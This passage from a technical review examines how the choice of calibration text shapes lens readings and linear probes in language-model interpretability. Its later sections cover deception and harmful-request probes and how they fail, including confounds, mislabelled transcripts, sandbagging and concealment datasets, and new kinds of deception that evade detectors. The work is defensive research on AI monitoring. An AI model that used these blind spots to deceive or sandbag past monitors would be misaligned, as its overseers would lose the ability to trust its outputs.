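Gurnee and colleagues also describe the restriction only in general terms, so it is unclear how much the restricted text differed from the default text. "No meaningful improvement" could mean that the scores stayed the same or that they got worse. Their test shows that the default text was a reasonable choice for finding known concepts in Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't contradict the finding that English and Chinese lenses disagree on other models.

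The highest stability figures come from *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* by Shi and colleagues, which reports rank correlations of 0.964 to 0.990 across calibration texts. Their latent state stability (LSS) score measures how much a model's internal representation of a fact or maths problem changes when the question's wording, format, context or language changes.

LSS uses a Jacobian lens but never decodes anything into words. The calculation has four steps:

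1. Multiply the activation at the last input token by the lens matrix, and average the results over questions of the same type about the same item.
2. Fit one rotation, rescaling and shift that brings all the items, as represented under the new type of question, as close as possible to their original positions.
3. Measure how far each item still is from its original position, and divide by the typical distance between different items of the same kind.
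4. Combine the results over question types and over the last quarter of the model's layers into a drift D, and report 1/(1 + D).

An item that remains half the typical distance from its original position has D = 0.5 and a score of about 0.67.

Some changes to a lens don't affect its LSS scores. Suppose one calibration text gives the matrix J and another gives cRJ, where R is a rotation and c is a positive scale factor. The fit in step 2 adjusts for the rotation, and c cancels in step 3, so every LSS score stays the same. But the unembedding matrix is not rotated to match, so the two lenses could rank completely different words first.

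The second step also removes much of the effect of changing language on the activations. If asking in French shifts the activations for all items in the same way, the fit removes that shift before the score is computed. Across question types, these shared shifts made up 93.2 to 95.8 per cent of the squared change. Removing them makes sense for a score about individual facts, but it makes LSS poor at detecting a general shift between languages.

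The high correlations are still informative, because two calibration texts could easily give matrices that differ by more than a rotation and a rescaling. LSS is also sensitive to some changes of method. When Shi and colleagues replaced the lens outputs with raw activations or their projections onto a few main directions, the correlations fell to between 0.373 and 0.780. Lenses fitted on different texts therefore preserve more of the relevant geometry than those alternatives.

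It is hard to judge how far this result extends. The default lenses were fitted on 128 passages from the Pile, each 128 tokens long, but the replacement texts aren't identified. If they were all in English, the result is little evidence about the effect of changing the language. The comparison also lacks a refit on the same kind of text, which would have shown how close to 1 the correlation could have been.

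*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found stability in another broad measure. It fitted lenses for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts, and compared how the tokens' directions were arranged at different layers. A broad division between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and the pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000. This is evidence about the amount of text, not the kind. Like LSS, the paper's similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, ignores rotations, so it can miss changes in which word a vector decodes into.

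The closest evidence on changes in subject matter comes from a related method for vision-language models. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) estimates a separate Jacobian for each of five domains (colours, materials, shapes, activities and object names). Each Jacobian maps the model's visual tokens to its vocabulary. The paper tests each one on the other four domains, allowing only answers from the domain being tested.

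Every Jacobian worked well above chance in every other domain, but accuracy for activities and object names fell by up to 28 percentage points with a Jacobian from another domain. In all five domains, the Jacobian fitted on that domain was the most accurate on concepts not used in the fit. The paper concludes that the mapping is partly universal and partly domain-specific. This result resembles the overlap between English and Chinese lenses, although it comes from images and a different fitting procedure.

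The stability results and the language results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Two lenses could produce LSS scores that correlate at 0.99 and still give different top tokens in every case. Computing LSS with He and colleagues' English and Chinese lenses for Ministral, and with their same-language refits, would test this directly.

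## Tuned lenses and other maps trained to match the output

He and colleagues compared languages for Jacobian and ridge lenses, but not for tuned lenses. The evidence on tuned lenses is older and less direct. It comes from two small checks in 2026 and from transfer tests in the original 2023 paper, which changed the layer or the model but not the calibration text. Tuned lenses are also trained to match the model's output, so they tend to show that output instead of the steps that lead to it. This problem is separate from dependence on the calibration text, but easy to mistake for it.

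### Training and the transfer tests of 2023

The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose and colleagues first corrected this with the offset b, and then included the matrix A because the covariance of the activations changes from layer to layer. This change, which arises partly because a few dimensions vary much more at some layers than at others, can make the unembedding decode an earlier layer incorrectly.

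"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" applied the lens trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to the activations of another. The loss in accuracy was usually small for nearby layers, and smaller when the two layers' activations had more similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78). Covariance also depends on the text, so by analogy a lens should transfer better between kinds of text that produce similar covariances, but this experiment changed only the layer.

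They also tested whether a lens transfers to a fine-tuned model by training one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on its chat version, Vicuna 13B, then using both to read Vicuna. On general text from RedPajama, the LLaMA lens diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than the Vicuna lens did. On conversations from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Both did much better than the logit lens.

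This result supports using the same lens to follow a model through fine-tuning without refitting it. It is weak evidence about calibration text, because both lenses were trained on RedPajama. A lens trained on conversations might have matched the model's output on the conversations more closely than either, or ranked different words first. The test also measured average divergence from the output, which can stay the same while individual readings change.

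### A learned constant can look like a reading

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's offset in Claude Sonnet 4.5's early layers, it gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. The tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity in those layers, so its advantage in predicting the output comes from the offset, which is the same for every input. They conclude that the tuned lens is "ignoring the input".

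Strictly speaking, the reading can still vary. If A is the identity, and we leave the normalisation aside, a token with unembedding row w gets the score

w·(h + b) = w·h + w·b.

The first term is the logit lens's score, which is mostly noise this early in the model. The second is a fixed offset for each token. Suppose the logit lens gives "the" a score of 1 and the fragment "vah" a score of 3 on one input, and scores of 2 and 1.5 on another. If the offset adds 4 to "the" and nothing to "vah", "the" ranks first on both inputs. The reading now looks sensible, but only because of the offset, which is the same for every input.

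The calibration text determines which tokens get the bonus. Consider a lens that must give the same probabilities q for every activation. Its training loss is

E[KL(m ‖ q)] = E[Σᵥ mᵥ log mᵥ] − Σᵥ E[mᵥ] log qᵥ,

where mᵥ is the model's final probability for token v. Only the last term depends on q, and the loss is smallest when qᵥ = E[mᵥ]. The best constant reading is therefore the model's average prediction over the calibration text, which for a good model is close to how often each token occurs there. A constant lens trained on English prose might show "the" for every activation, while one trained on program code might show a line break.

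Such a lens can still seem accurate. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ten most frequent tokens make up about 23 to 25 per cent of English Wikipedia. The most frequent one must therefore account for at least 2.3 per cent, and a lens that always predicted it would be right at least that often. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of a 12-layer model, found that before the first layer, the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for the logit lens. Always predicting the same token could account for much of this gain, although the tokenizer and text may differ from those behind the Wikipedia figure.

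Gupta and colleagues applied published tuned lenses to passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75 per cent of cases, compared with about a third for the model's final predictions. About 80 per cent of these early readings differed from the final prediction. They attribute the readings to the model itself, arguing that it starts with guesses based on word frequency and refines them as it gathers context.

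To check whether the lens itself caused this pattern, they retrained it with a thousandth of the usual updates for the most frequent token. That token still dominated the early readings, so they conclude that the pattern reflects the information in the early layers.

This doesn't rule out a learned constant. The lens is trained on the model's whole probability distribution, so it can learn to give a common token some probability even from positions where a different token comes next. If the model gives "the" an average probability of 3 per cent at those positions, and no other token averages more, the best constant still ranks "the" first. On both accounts, early activations contain little usable information about the next token, but the accounts differ on whether the common words come from the model or from the lens. The offset experiment suggests they come from the lens, though it used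 a different model.

A simple control is to apply the lens to an activation from an unrelated passage, or to the average activation. If the lens still ranks the same word first, that word isn't evidence about the original input.

Removing b is not a complete remedy, because a lens can also obtain a constant from the activations themselves. Belrose and colleagues note that a probe can use a direction along which every activation has a large and nearly fixed component as an implicit offset. The same could happen with a Jacobian lens, which has no explicit offset. If μ is the average activation over the input text, then

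Jh = Jμ + J(h − μ),

and the first term is the same for every activation. Comparing a reading with that of μ would show which words come from this term.

The problem probably affects mainly early layers. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues searched for directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. The sizes of the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. By that depth, the tuned lens evidently used information in the activations that the model also used.

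### Why the output appears too early

Even at layers where the tuned lens does use the activation, it is trained to match the model's final predictions, so an intermediate step such as "Mars" is never the target unless the model is about to write it. As with a constant lens, the best reading for any group of activations that a lens can't tell apart is the average of the model's final predictions over that group. As a lens distinguishes activations more finely, its reading moves from the average output over the whole text towards the output on the particular input. The software documentation from FAR and EleutherAI describes a tuned-lens reading as the best prediction that the intermediate activations allow.

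Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts: multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. In each prompt, the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position and compared the lenses' pass@k scores.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, and a lens trained to match the output should show that token.

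Individual prompts followed the same pattern. On a protein sequence, the tuned lens showed the next letter, and on a face drawn in text characters it showed whitespace. Some intermediate concepts ("Mars", "big" and "nine") did appear at certain layers on the relevant prompts, but they ranked below the predicted output.

Showing the output early can also mislead someone choosing where to intervene. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to change Gemma-2-2B's answers by adding a vector to its activations, the difference between the average activation for a target answer and the average for other answers. He compared the layer where this worked best with the layer where each lens most often ranked the correct answer first:

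| Task | Best layer | Layer chosen by logit lens (share of best effect) | Layer chosen by tuned lens (share of best effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

On three of the five tasks, the tuned lens pointed to a layer before the best one. It could predict the answer at that layer, but pushing the activation towards the answer had less effect there. For arithmetic it pointed to a layer after the best one, and for geography it pointed to the right layer. Billa's explanation is that the added vector reaches the output through the model's own unembedding, without the tuned lens's learned correction.

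Different calibration text might fix the problem by changing which word the lens ranks first. Suppose a lens can't distinguish between 100 positions where the model is representing Mars. If the model writes "red" next at 70 of them and "Mars" at 30, the lens best matches the output by giving "red" 70 per cent and "Mars" 30 per cent at every position. With text in which the model usually names the planet before describing it, the split might be 20 per cent "red" and 80 per cent "Mars", so "Mars" would rank first.

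That would work only for concepts that the model often writes out in the new text. It would also fail if the lens could distinguish the two kinds of position, because it would then show "red" whenever the model was about to write "red". With new text, the lens still averages over the model's outputs, though different ones. Changing the objective doesn't remove the dependence on text, since Jacobian lenses aren't trained to match the output and still change with the language they are fitted on.

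### Two later checks with other text

Billa comes closest to testing tuned lenses on different calibration text. He trained a lens for Pythia-2.8B on 100 million tokens of C4, a filtered web crawl, and compared it with the official lens, which Belrose and colleagues trained on validation text from the Pile. For the same five kinds of task, he recorded how often each lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer. The two lenses' accuracy profiles correlated at 0.94 to 0.99.

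The agreement suggests that the depth at which answers emerge is robust to the choice of calibration text, especially since Billa also used a different optimiser and more text. But the correlation is a coarse measure, because if accuracy rises towards the output under both lenses, their profiles will correlate strongly even if they succeed on different prompts. It also leaves out everything a lens shows other than the correct answer, and the two corpora compared, C4 and the Pile, are both mostly English.

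The other check used much narrower text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when measurements on an open model support claims about a closed one. One of their tests used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. At each layer, they calculated the log-odds of "true" over "false" and how much they changed when a sentence was deleted from the prompt. They then measured how strongly these numbers correlated between models.

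They mainly used the logit lens. As a check, they trained tuned lenses on a separate set of BoolQ questions and applied both kinds of lens to 100 held-out prompts, divided into 569 segments. The choice of lens did not appear to affect the results significantly. They call the check exploratory because it used one random seed, only some of the layers, and a different training budget for each model.

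The comparison was between a tuned lens and no fitting at all, so it can't show whether BoolQ was a better or worse calibration text than general prose. The measure would also miss most of the effect of a learned constant. Let v be the unembedding row for "true" minus the row for "false". If A is close to the identity, and we again leave normalisation aside, the log-odds are

v·(h + b) = v·h + v·b.

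The last term is the same for every prompt, so it has no effect on a correlation, and it cancels when one subtracts the log-odds after a deletion from the log-odds before it. For example, if the logit lens gives log-odds of −2, −1 and 1 on three prompts and this term adds 5, the new values are 3, 4 and 6. The correlation with another model is unchanged, but the lens now favours "true" on all three prompts instead of one.

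A direct test would be to train two tuned lenses on separate samples of BoolQ and two on separate samples of general prose, then count how often their top tokens differ on the same activations.

### The template lens and its author

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can't show a word such as "photosynthesis" that the model splits into several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens for such words. They listed about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write short passages for each one, varying the topic, framing and register. Each passage had to lead naturally to the word and stop just before it, without using the word earlier.

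They ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position. If μ_w is the average for word w, μ the average for the other words, and Σ the covariance over all the passages, the template for w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

This is essentially a whitened probe, with the passages for one word as positive examples and the passages for all other words as negatives. One reads an activation by measuring how far it points along each template.

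Stein's lemma connects the templates to the Jacobian lens. Let g(h) be the probability that the model continues with w. For Gaussian activations, the average gradient of g is Σ⁻¹E[g(h)(h − μ)], where μ is now the average over all the passages. If g is 1 on the passages for w and 0 on the rest, and each of n words has the same number of passages, this equals Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ)/n. With no penalty, the template is the same vector up to a scale factor. In this idealised case, a template is an average derivative, like a Jacobian lens direction, but averaged over passages written by Claude instead of pretraining-like text.

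The template lens can show concepts that span several tokens, as its designers intended. On a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail". Over 126 multi-step questions, the template lens did about as well on multi-token concepts as on single-token ones, whereas the Jacobian lens got much worse as concepts got longer. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German".

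It also shares some of the tuned lens's faults. It sometimes shows the answer too early, as expected, since each template is fitted to predict the next word. Even so, at the final layer, its top ten words included the next word only 67 per cent of the time on transcripts where that word was in its vocabulary. A few words also kept appearing in transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues removed these words from the vocabulary. This worked, but they acknowledge that it is not a principled solution.

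Who writes the passages can affect the readings, because a writer may have habits tied to particular words. If Claude usually introduces "photosynthesis" through a school lesson, for example, the template for "photosynthesis" will partly detect classrooms. A habit that Claude shows equally in every passage doesn't have this effect, because it adds the same vector to μ_w and μ and so cancels.

Habits that Claude's passages share can still affect the covariance. Suppose the passages vary little in informality, with a variance of 0.1 in that direction, and the passages for one word are 0.2 more informal than average. Without a penalty, whitening gives informality a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 in that word's template. In a casual conversation where informality is 3 above average, informality adds 6 to the word's score, whatever the topic. This might explain some of the recurring irrelevant words, though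 Gurnee and colleagues don't identify their cause.

The successful swaps suggest that the templates capture more than Claude's writing habits, but Claude wrote all the passages used to build them. One could measure the author's influence by building templates from four sets of passages (two by Claude, one by another model and one by people), with the same words and number of passages in each. If the irrelevant words changed with the author but not between Claude's two sets, the author's habits would be the likely cause.

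## Linear probes and the choice of labelled examples

Calibration text supplies the activations used to fit a linear probe, as it does for a lens, and its labels define the property that the probe measures. New calibration text can therefore change the estimate of the same property, or cause the probe to measure a different property under the same name.

### A two-feature example

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for deception and one for role-play, each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A researcher gets deceptive examples by asking a model to play a con artist, and uses ordinary replies as honest examples. The class means are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the difference-of-means direction is (1, 1).

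A second researcher collects all four combinations of the features in equal numbers. The deceptive mean is (1, ½) and the honest mean is (0, ½), so the direction is (1, 0).

| Reply | Activation | Score with (1, 1) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Plain deception | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Honest role-play | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Deceptive role-play | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

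The con-artist probe gives honest role-play the same score as plain deception. It still perfectly separates deceptive from honest replies on held-out examples from its own dataset, where every deceptive reply scores 2 and every honest one scores 0. Adding honest role-play to the dataset would help, whereas more con-artist examples would change nothing. The researcher could then even drop the plain replies, since deceptive role-play minus honest role-play is (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0).

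Real confounds are usually partial. If 90 per cent of the deceptive examples and 10 per cent of the honest ones are role-play, the difference between the means is (1, 0.8), only a little better than with a complete confound. Whitening can reduce the weight on role-play much further, because role-play varies within each class. Its within-class variance is 0.09, and if that of deception is 0.01, the whitened weights are 1/0.01 = 100 and 0.8/0.09 ≈ 8.9, or about (1, 0.09) after rescaling. This works only if the labelled examples include at least a few cases of honest role-play or of deception without role-play, since otherwise nothing in them distinguishes the two.

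### Confounded and mistaken labels

Published probes have this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception, which differed mainly in their calibration text. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered about 1,500 yes/no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

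In these transcripts, the system prompt alone predicts whether the reply is true. This also holds for the calibration text of several of the eight probes. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false replies after the same character's prompt. Many of the probes failed to separate true replies from false ones, particularly in this second version.

To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers built three test sets in which truth runs against something that usually goes with it:

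- For likelihood, the prompt contains examples that reward false answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- For persona belief, the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to voice it.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer has them.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, fitted on elementary facts plus answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three and had the best overall results. Better examples fixed much of the problem without a more complicated probe. But the researchers designed these examples after seeing what had gone wrong, so passing the tests is weaker evidence about confounds that nobody has thought of.

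*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, tested existing deception probes on honest controls, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, and a translation of such a line. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. Truth probes can similarly fail on negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on plain factual statements at layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUC near 0. Probes at middle layers ranked them correctly. Perhaps the early layers represent whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France, but do not yet account for negation.

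Even with no confound, the labels depend on how researchers define a lie. Von Klinski's team calls a reply a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) include a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. They label a true statement there as a lie because the user expects a false one, whereas von Klinski's team would label it honest.

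Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, checked the labels in one widely used set of transcripts, where a model may give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. Their automated check contradicted 34 per cent of the "lying" labels and 13 per cent of the "honest" ones.

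Random mistakes of this kind do less damage than one might expect. If a share a of the examples labelled deceptive are really honest, and a share b of those labelled honest are really deceptive, the difference between the class means becomes

δ′ = (1 − a − b) δ.

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.13, δ shrinks to 53 per cent of its length but keeps its direction unless the mislabelled examples differ from the rest of their true class, as they would if many were replies that were wrong through ignorance.

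### The 70.6 per cent result

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, a paper later retitled *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured which choices in fitting a deception probe matter most. They used a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had introduced in 2025:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
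2. Insert it as the model's reply after a system prompt that asks for honesty, and again after one that asks for deception.
3. Drop the last five tokens, so that the reply usually stops before it becomes true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the remaining activations which prompt came before.

The label records the prompt and not whether the model said anything false. The model doesn't even write the reply.

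Natarajan's team fitted 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompt pair, set of facts, layer (20, 25 or 31) and tokens. The facts came from an existing collection or from 11 new ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about 200 facts in each. The main model was Gemma 2 9B.

They scored each probe by its AUC on 150 replies the model wrote itself, half honest and half deceptive. The replies came from three datasets, in which the model had an incentive to lie in a fictional scenario, tried to convince a user of something, or followed an instruction to deceive.

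An analysis of variance then split the differences in AUC among the choices. If m is the average AUC of all the probes, and mₖ is the average of the nₖ probes that used option k of some choice, that choice's share is

Σₖ nₖ(mₖ − m)² / Σᵢ (AUCᵢ − m)²,

where the lower sum runs over every probe. The prompt pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance, the layer 2.7 per cent, the set of facts 2.5 per cent and the choice of tokens 0.6 per cent. The other 23.6 per cent was unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0 per cent.

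Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the facts. The results also fit the two roles of a probe's calibration text, since the prompts determine what the labels mean and the facts only supply material to go with them. Switching between sets of similar facts is close to refitting on fresh text, and it made little difference.

Some of the contrast, however, comes from the design, in which each fact appears under both prompts. If a reply's activation is roughly the sum of a part from the prompt and a part from the fact, the facts contribute equally to both class means and cancel in the difference between them. The content could matter a great deal in a dataset where the deceptive and honest replies covered different subjects.

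The share of variance that a choice explains also depends on how widely the experimenters varied each choice. Suppose prompt pair A gives AUCs of 0.90 and 0.86 with two sets of facts, and pair B gives 0.60 and 0.56. Each prompt pair's average is 0.15 from the overall mean and each fact set's average is 0.02 from it, so the prompts explain 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.02²), or 98 per cent, of the variance. If the fact sets were more varied, with averages 0.10 from the mean, the same prompts would explain 69 per cent.

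The study's prompts were varied, but its facts were all short statements. Claude wrote 57 pairs of prompts, of which 16 targeted types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, 34 reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven were controls for harmless behaviour such as joking. The controls shouldn't detect deception well, so if the 2,000 probes included them, they alone would raise the prompts' share. The result is good evidence that the wording of the prompts matters for this kind of probe, but it doesn't establish 70.6 per cent as the figure for deception probes in general.

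### Specialised probes or one general detector

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which type of deception worries them and build a probe for it, instead of looking for a universal detector. They compared a generic honest/dishonest pair with the 16 specialised pairs on ten datasets. At least one specialised probe beat the generic one on every dataset, and the best one gained 0.108 in AUC on average. These are five of the ten:

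| Dataset | Generic probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Repeating those lies when challenged (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of something | 0.984 | 0.985 |

On the first dataset, the generic probe did worse than chance. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before two crashes. The generic probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe fitted on prompts about overt lies classed it as honest. The researchers suggest that the generic probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

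The researchers picked the best of the 16 probes for each dataset after seeing the results, so the gain of 0.108 is what one would get by always knowing which probe to use. Luck contributes to this figure. With about 200 replies, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the best of 16 equally good probes with independent errors would score about 0.07 above their average. The effect is smaller here because the probes partly share their errors on the same replies, and luck can't explain a gain as large as the 0.323 on the first dataset. But a single probe, chosen on separate validation data and used on every dataset, gained only 0.032.

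Two further checks suggest that the probes are partly specialised. When the researchers picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance. They also wrote test scenarios for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the generic probe for 12. Many of the probes overlap, however. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97.

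Cooney and colleagues tested a related idea on 31 models. They replaced the usual calibration text with the more varied sets from this study and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies not flagged. The median fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B, so the better choice of text can differ even between closely related models. They did not match each probe to one type of lie, so the results are stronger evidence against varied prompts as a general improvement than against specialisation.

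Running all the specialised probes at once also increases false alarms. If each of 16 probes wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies, and the errors are independent, then at least one probe flags 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent, of honest replies. Correlated probes would flag fewer honest replies between them, but they would also add less coverage.

The best evidence for a general detector comes from Ying and colleagues. They fitted probes to Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe fitted on any one kind worked well on the others. None worked on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user, or on the dataset where the user expects falsehoods, with an AUC of about 0.55 on both. But a probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on each.

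So this model has a direction that covers many types of dishonesty, even though fitting a probe on any single dataset doesn't find it. The probe doesn't track only factual truth, since such a probe would rank the dataset with reversed expectations backwards. The test used held-out examples from the same datasets the probe was fitted on, so it doesn't show that the probe would catch a type of lie missing from all of them. Ying's team warns that new kinds of deception may still evade a broadly fitted detector.

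Their results also help with an apparent conflict over geometry. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of truth probes from different tasks have a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that transfer works only between probes that are well aligned. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of activations on the test text:

(w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)).

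This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that text. It explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. In the two-feature example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, 0) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71. Their scores correlate perfectly on text where role-play does not vary, but the correlation is only 0.32 on text where role-play varies independently of deception and has nine times the variance. Whether two probes measure the same thing in practice therefore depends on the input text as well as on the probes' directions.

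Sometimes a dataset contains the information needed for a probe that transfers, but the fitted probe puts weight on the wrong directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B fitted on role-play deception had an AUC of 0.874 on replies that deny insider trading when questioned, 0.706 on reports that conceal it, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Refitting the probe on the same examples with only 8 to 15 directions, chosen with the help of labels from each new dataset, raised the AUC to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on deliberate underperformance.

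They also had a language model choose directions from a description of what each seemed to represent, without using the new datasets. This raised the AUC to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only to 0.662 on underperformance. Dropping a direction is like deleting the role-play entry in the two-feature example, but it is hard to know which direction to drop.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a case where transfer works without any such repair. Some prompts told Llama 3.1 70B to deceive or be honest. Others gave it an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and a second model labelled the replies. Probes fitted on spontaneous deception had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes fitted on instructed deception had an AUC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes fitted on spontaneous deception. The 0.918 came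 from the best of several token positions, so it may be slightly too high.

The probes transferred less well when they also had to identify the type of deception. Probes fitted on instructed examples correctly classified 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, but over 99 per cent of honest replies. They evidently misclassified most of the deceptive replies as honest. This is a problem for specialised probes, which researchers usually fit on instructed examples because those are easy to produce.

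High transfer scores can come from formatting that the prompts share, so they need checking. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers, but the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template that all the prompts shared. GPT-5 mini wrote the prompts for both of Luikham's settings, so shared formatting could have helped his probes too.

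On present evidence, a specialised probe makes sense for someone who knows the threat in advance and has realistic examples of it. Otherwise, it seems better to fit one probe on many kinds of deception, along with honest examples that share surface features with the deceptive ones. Neither approach works reliably on unfamiliar text yet, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging.

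### Harmful requests and benign look-alikes

People agree more easily on which requests are harmful than on which statements are lies, but the confounds are just as serious. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using harmful prompts from one of two collections and benign prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The probes were over 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. On two collections of harmful prompts that were not used for fitting, they detected 0 to 30.5 per cent of HarmBench and 0.4 to 43.4 per cent of AdvBench. They correctly classified 79 to 95 per cent of the prompts in Dolly, another set of benign instructions.

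These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so a shift in all the scores could explain some of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. One probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged 10 per cent of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts. At least a tenth of the benign prompts therefore scored higher than every harmful one, so no threshold could have fully separated the two sets.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept the rest, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these prompts as harmful. When the researchers reworded the same harmless questions, the probes correctly passed 83 to 100 per cent. On XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent. The probes had mostly learned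 the phrasing and vocabulary that distinguished the harmful collections from Alpaca.

A control tests only for the confound it varies. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), replacing words with synonyms lowered the probes' AUC by just 0.7 percentage points, and their AUC was at least 0.75 on harm categories left out of the fit. Yet in one setting, prompt length alone separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.995. Swapping synonyms hardly changes a prompt's length, so a probe that relied on length could easily have passed that test.

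### The text that sets the alarm

Changing a probe's threshold text, the examples used to set its alarm, alters its error rates even if the direction stays fixed. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 on ordinary honest replies, 1 on honest role-play and 3 on deception. With Gaussian scores, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of the threshold text has these effects:

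| Threshold text | Threshold | Ordinary replies flagged | Honest role-play flagged | Deception caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| Honest role-play | 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% | 37% |

Both rows describe the same probe. Its 75 per cent detection rate for deception at a 1 per cent false alarm rate depends on the choice of honest text.

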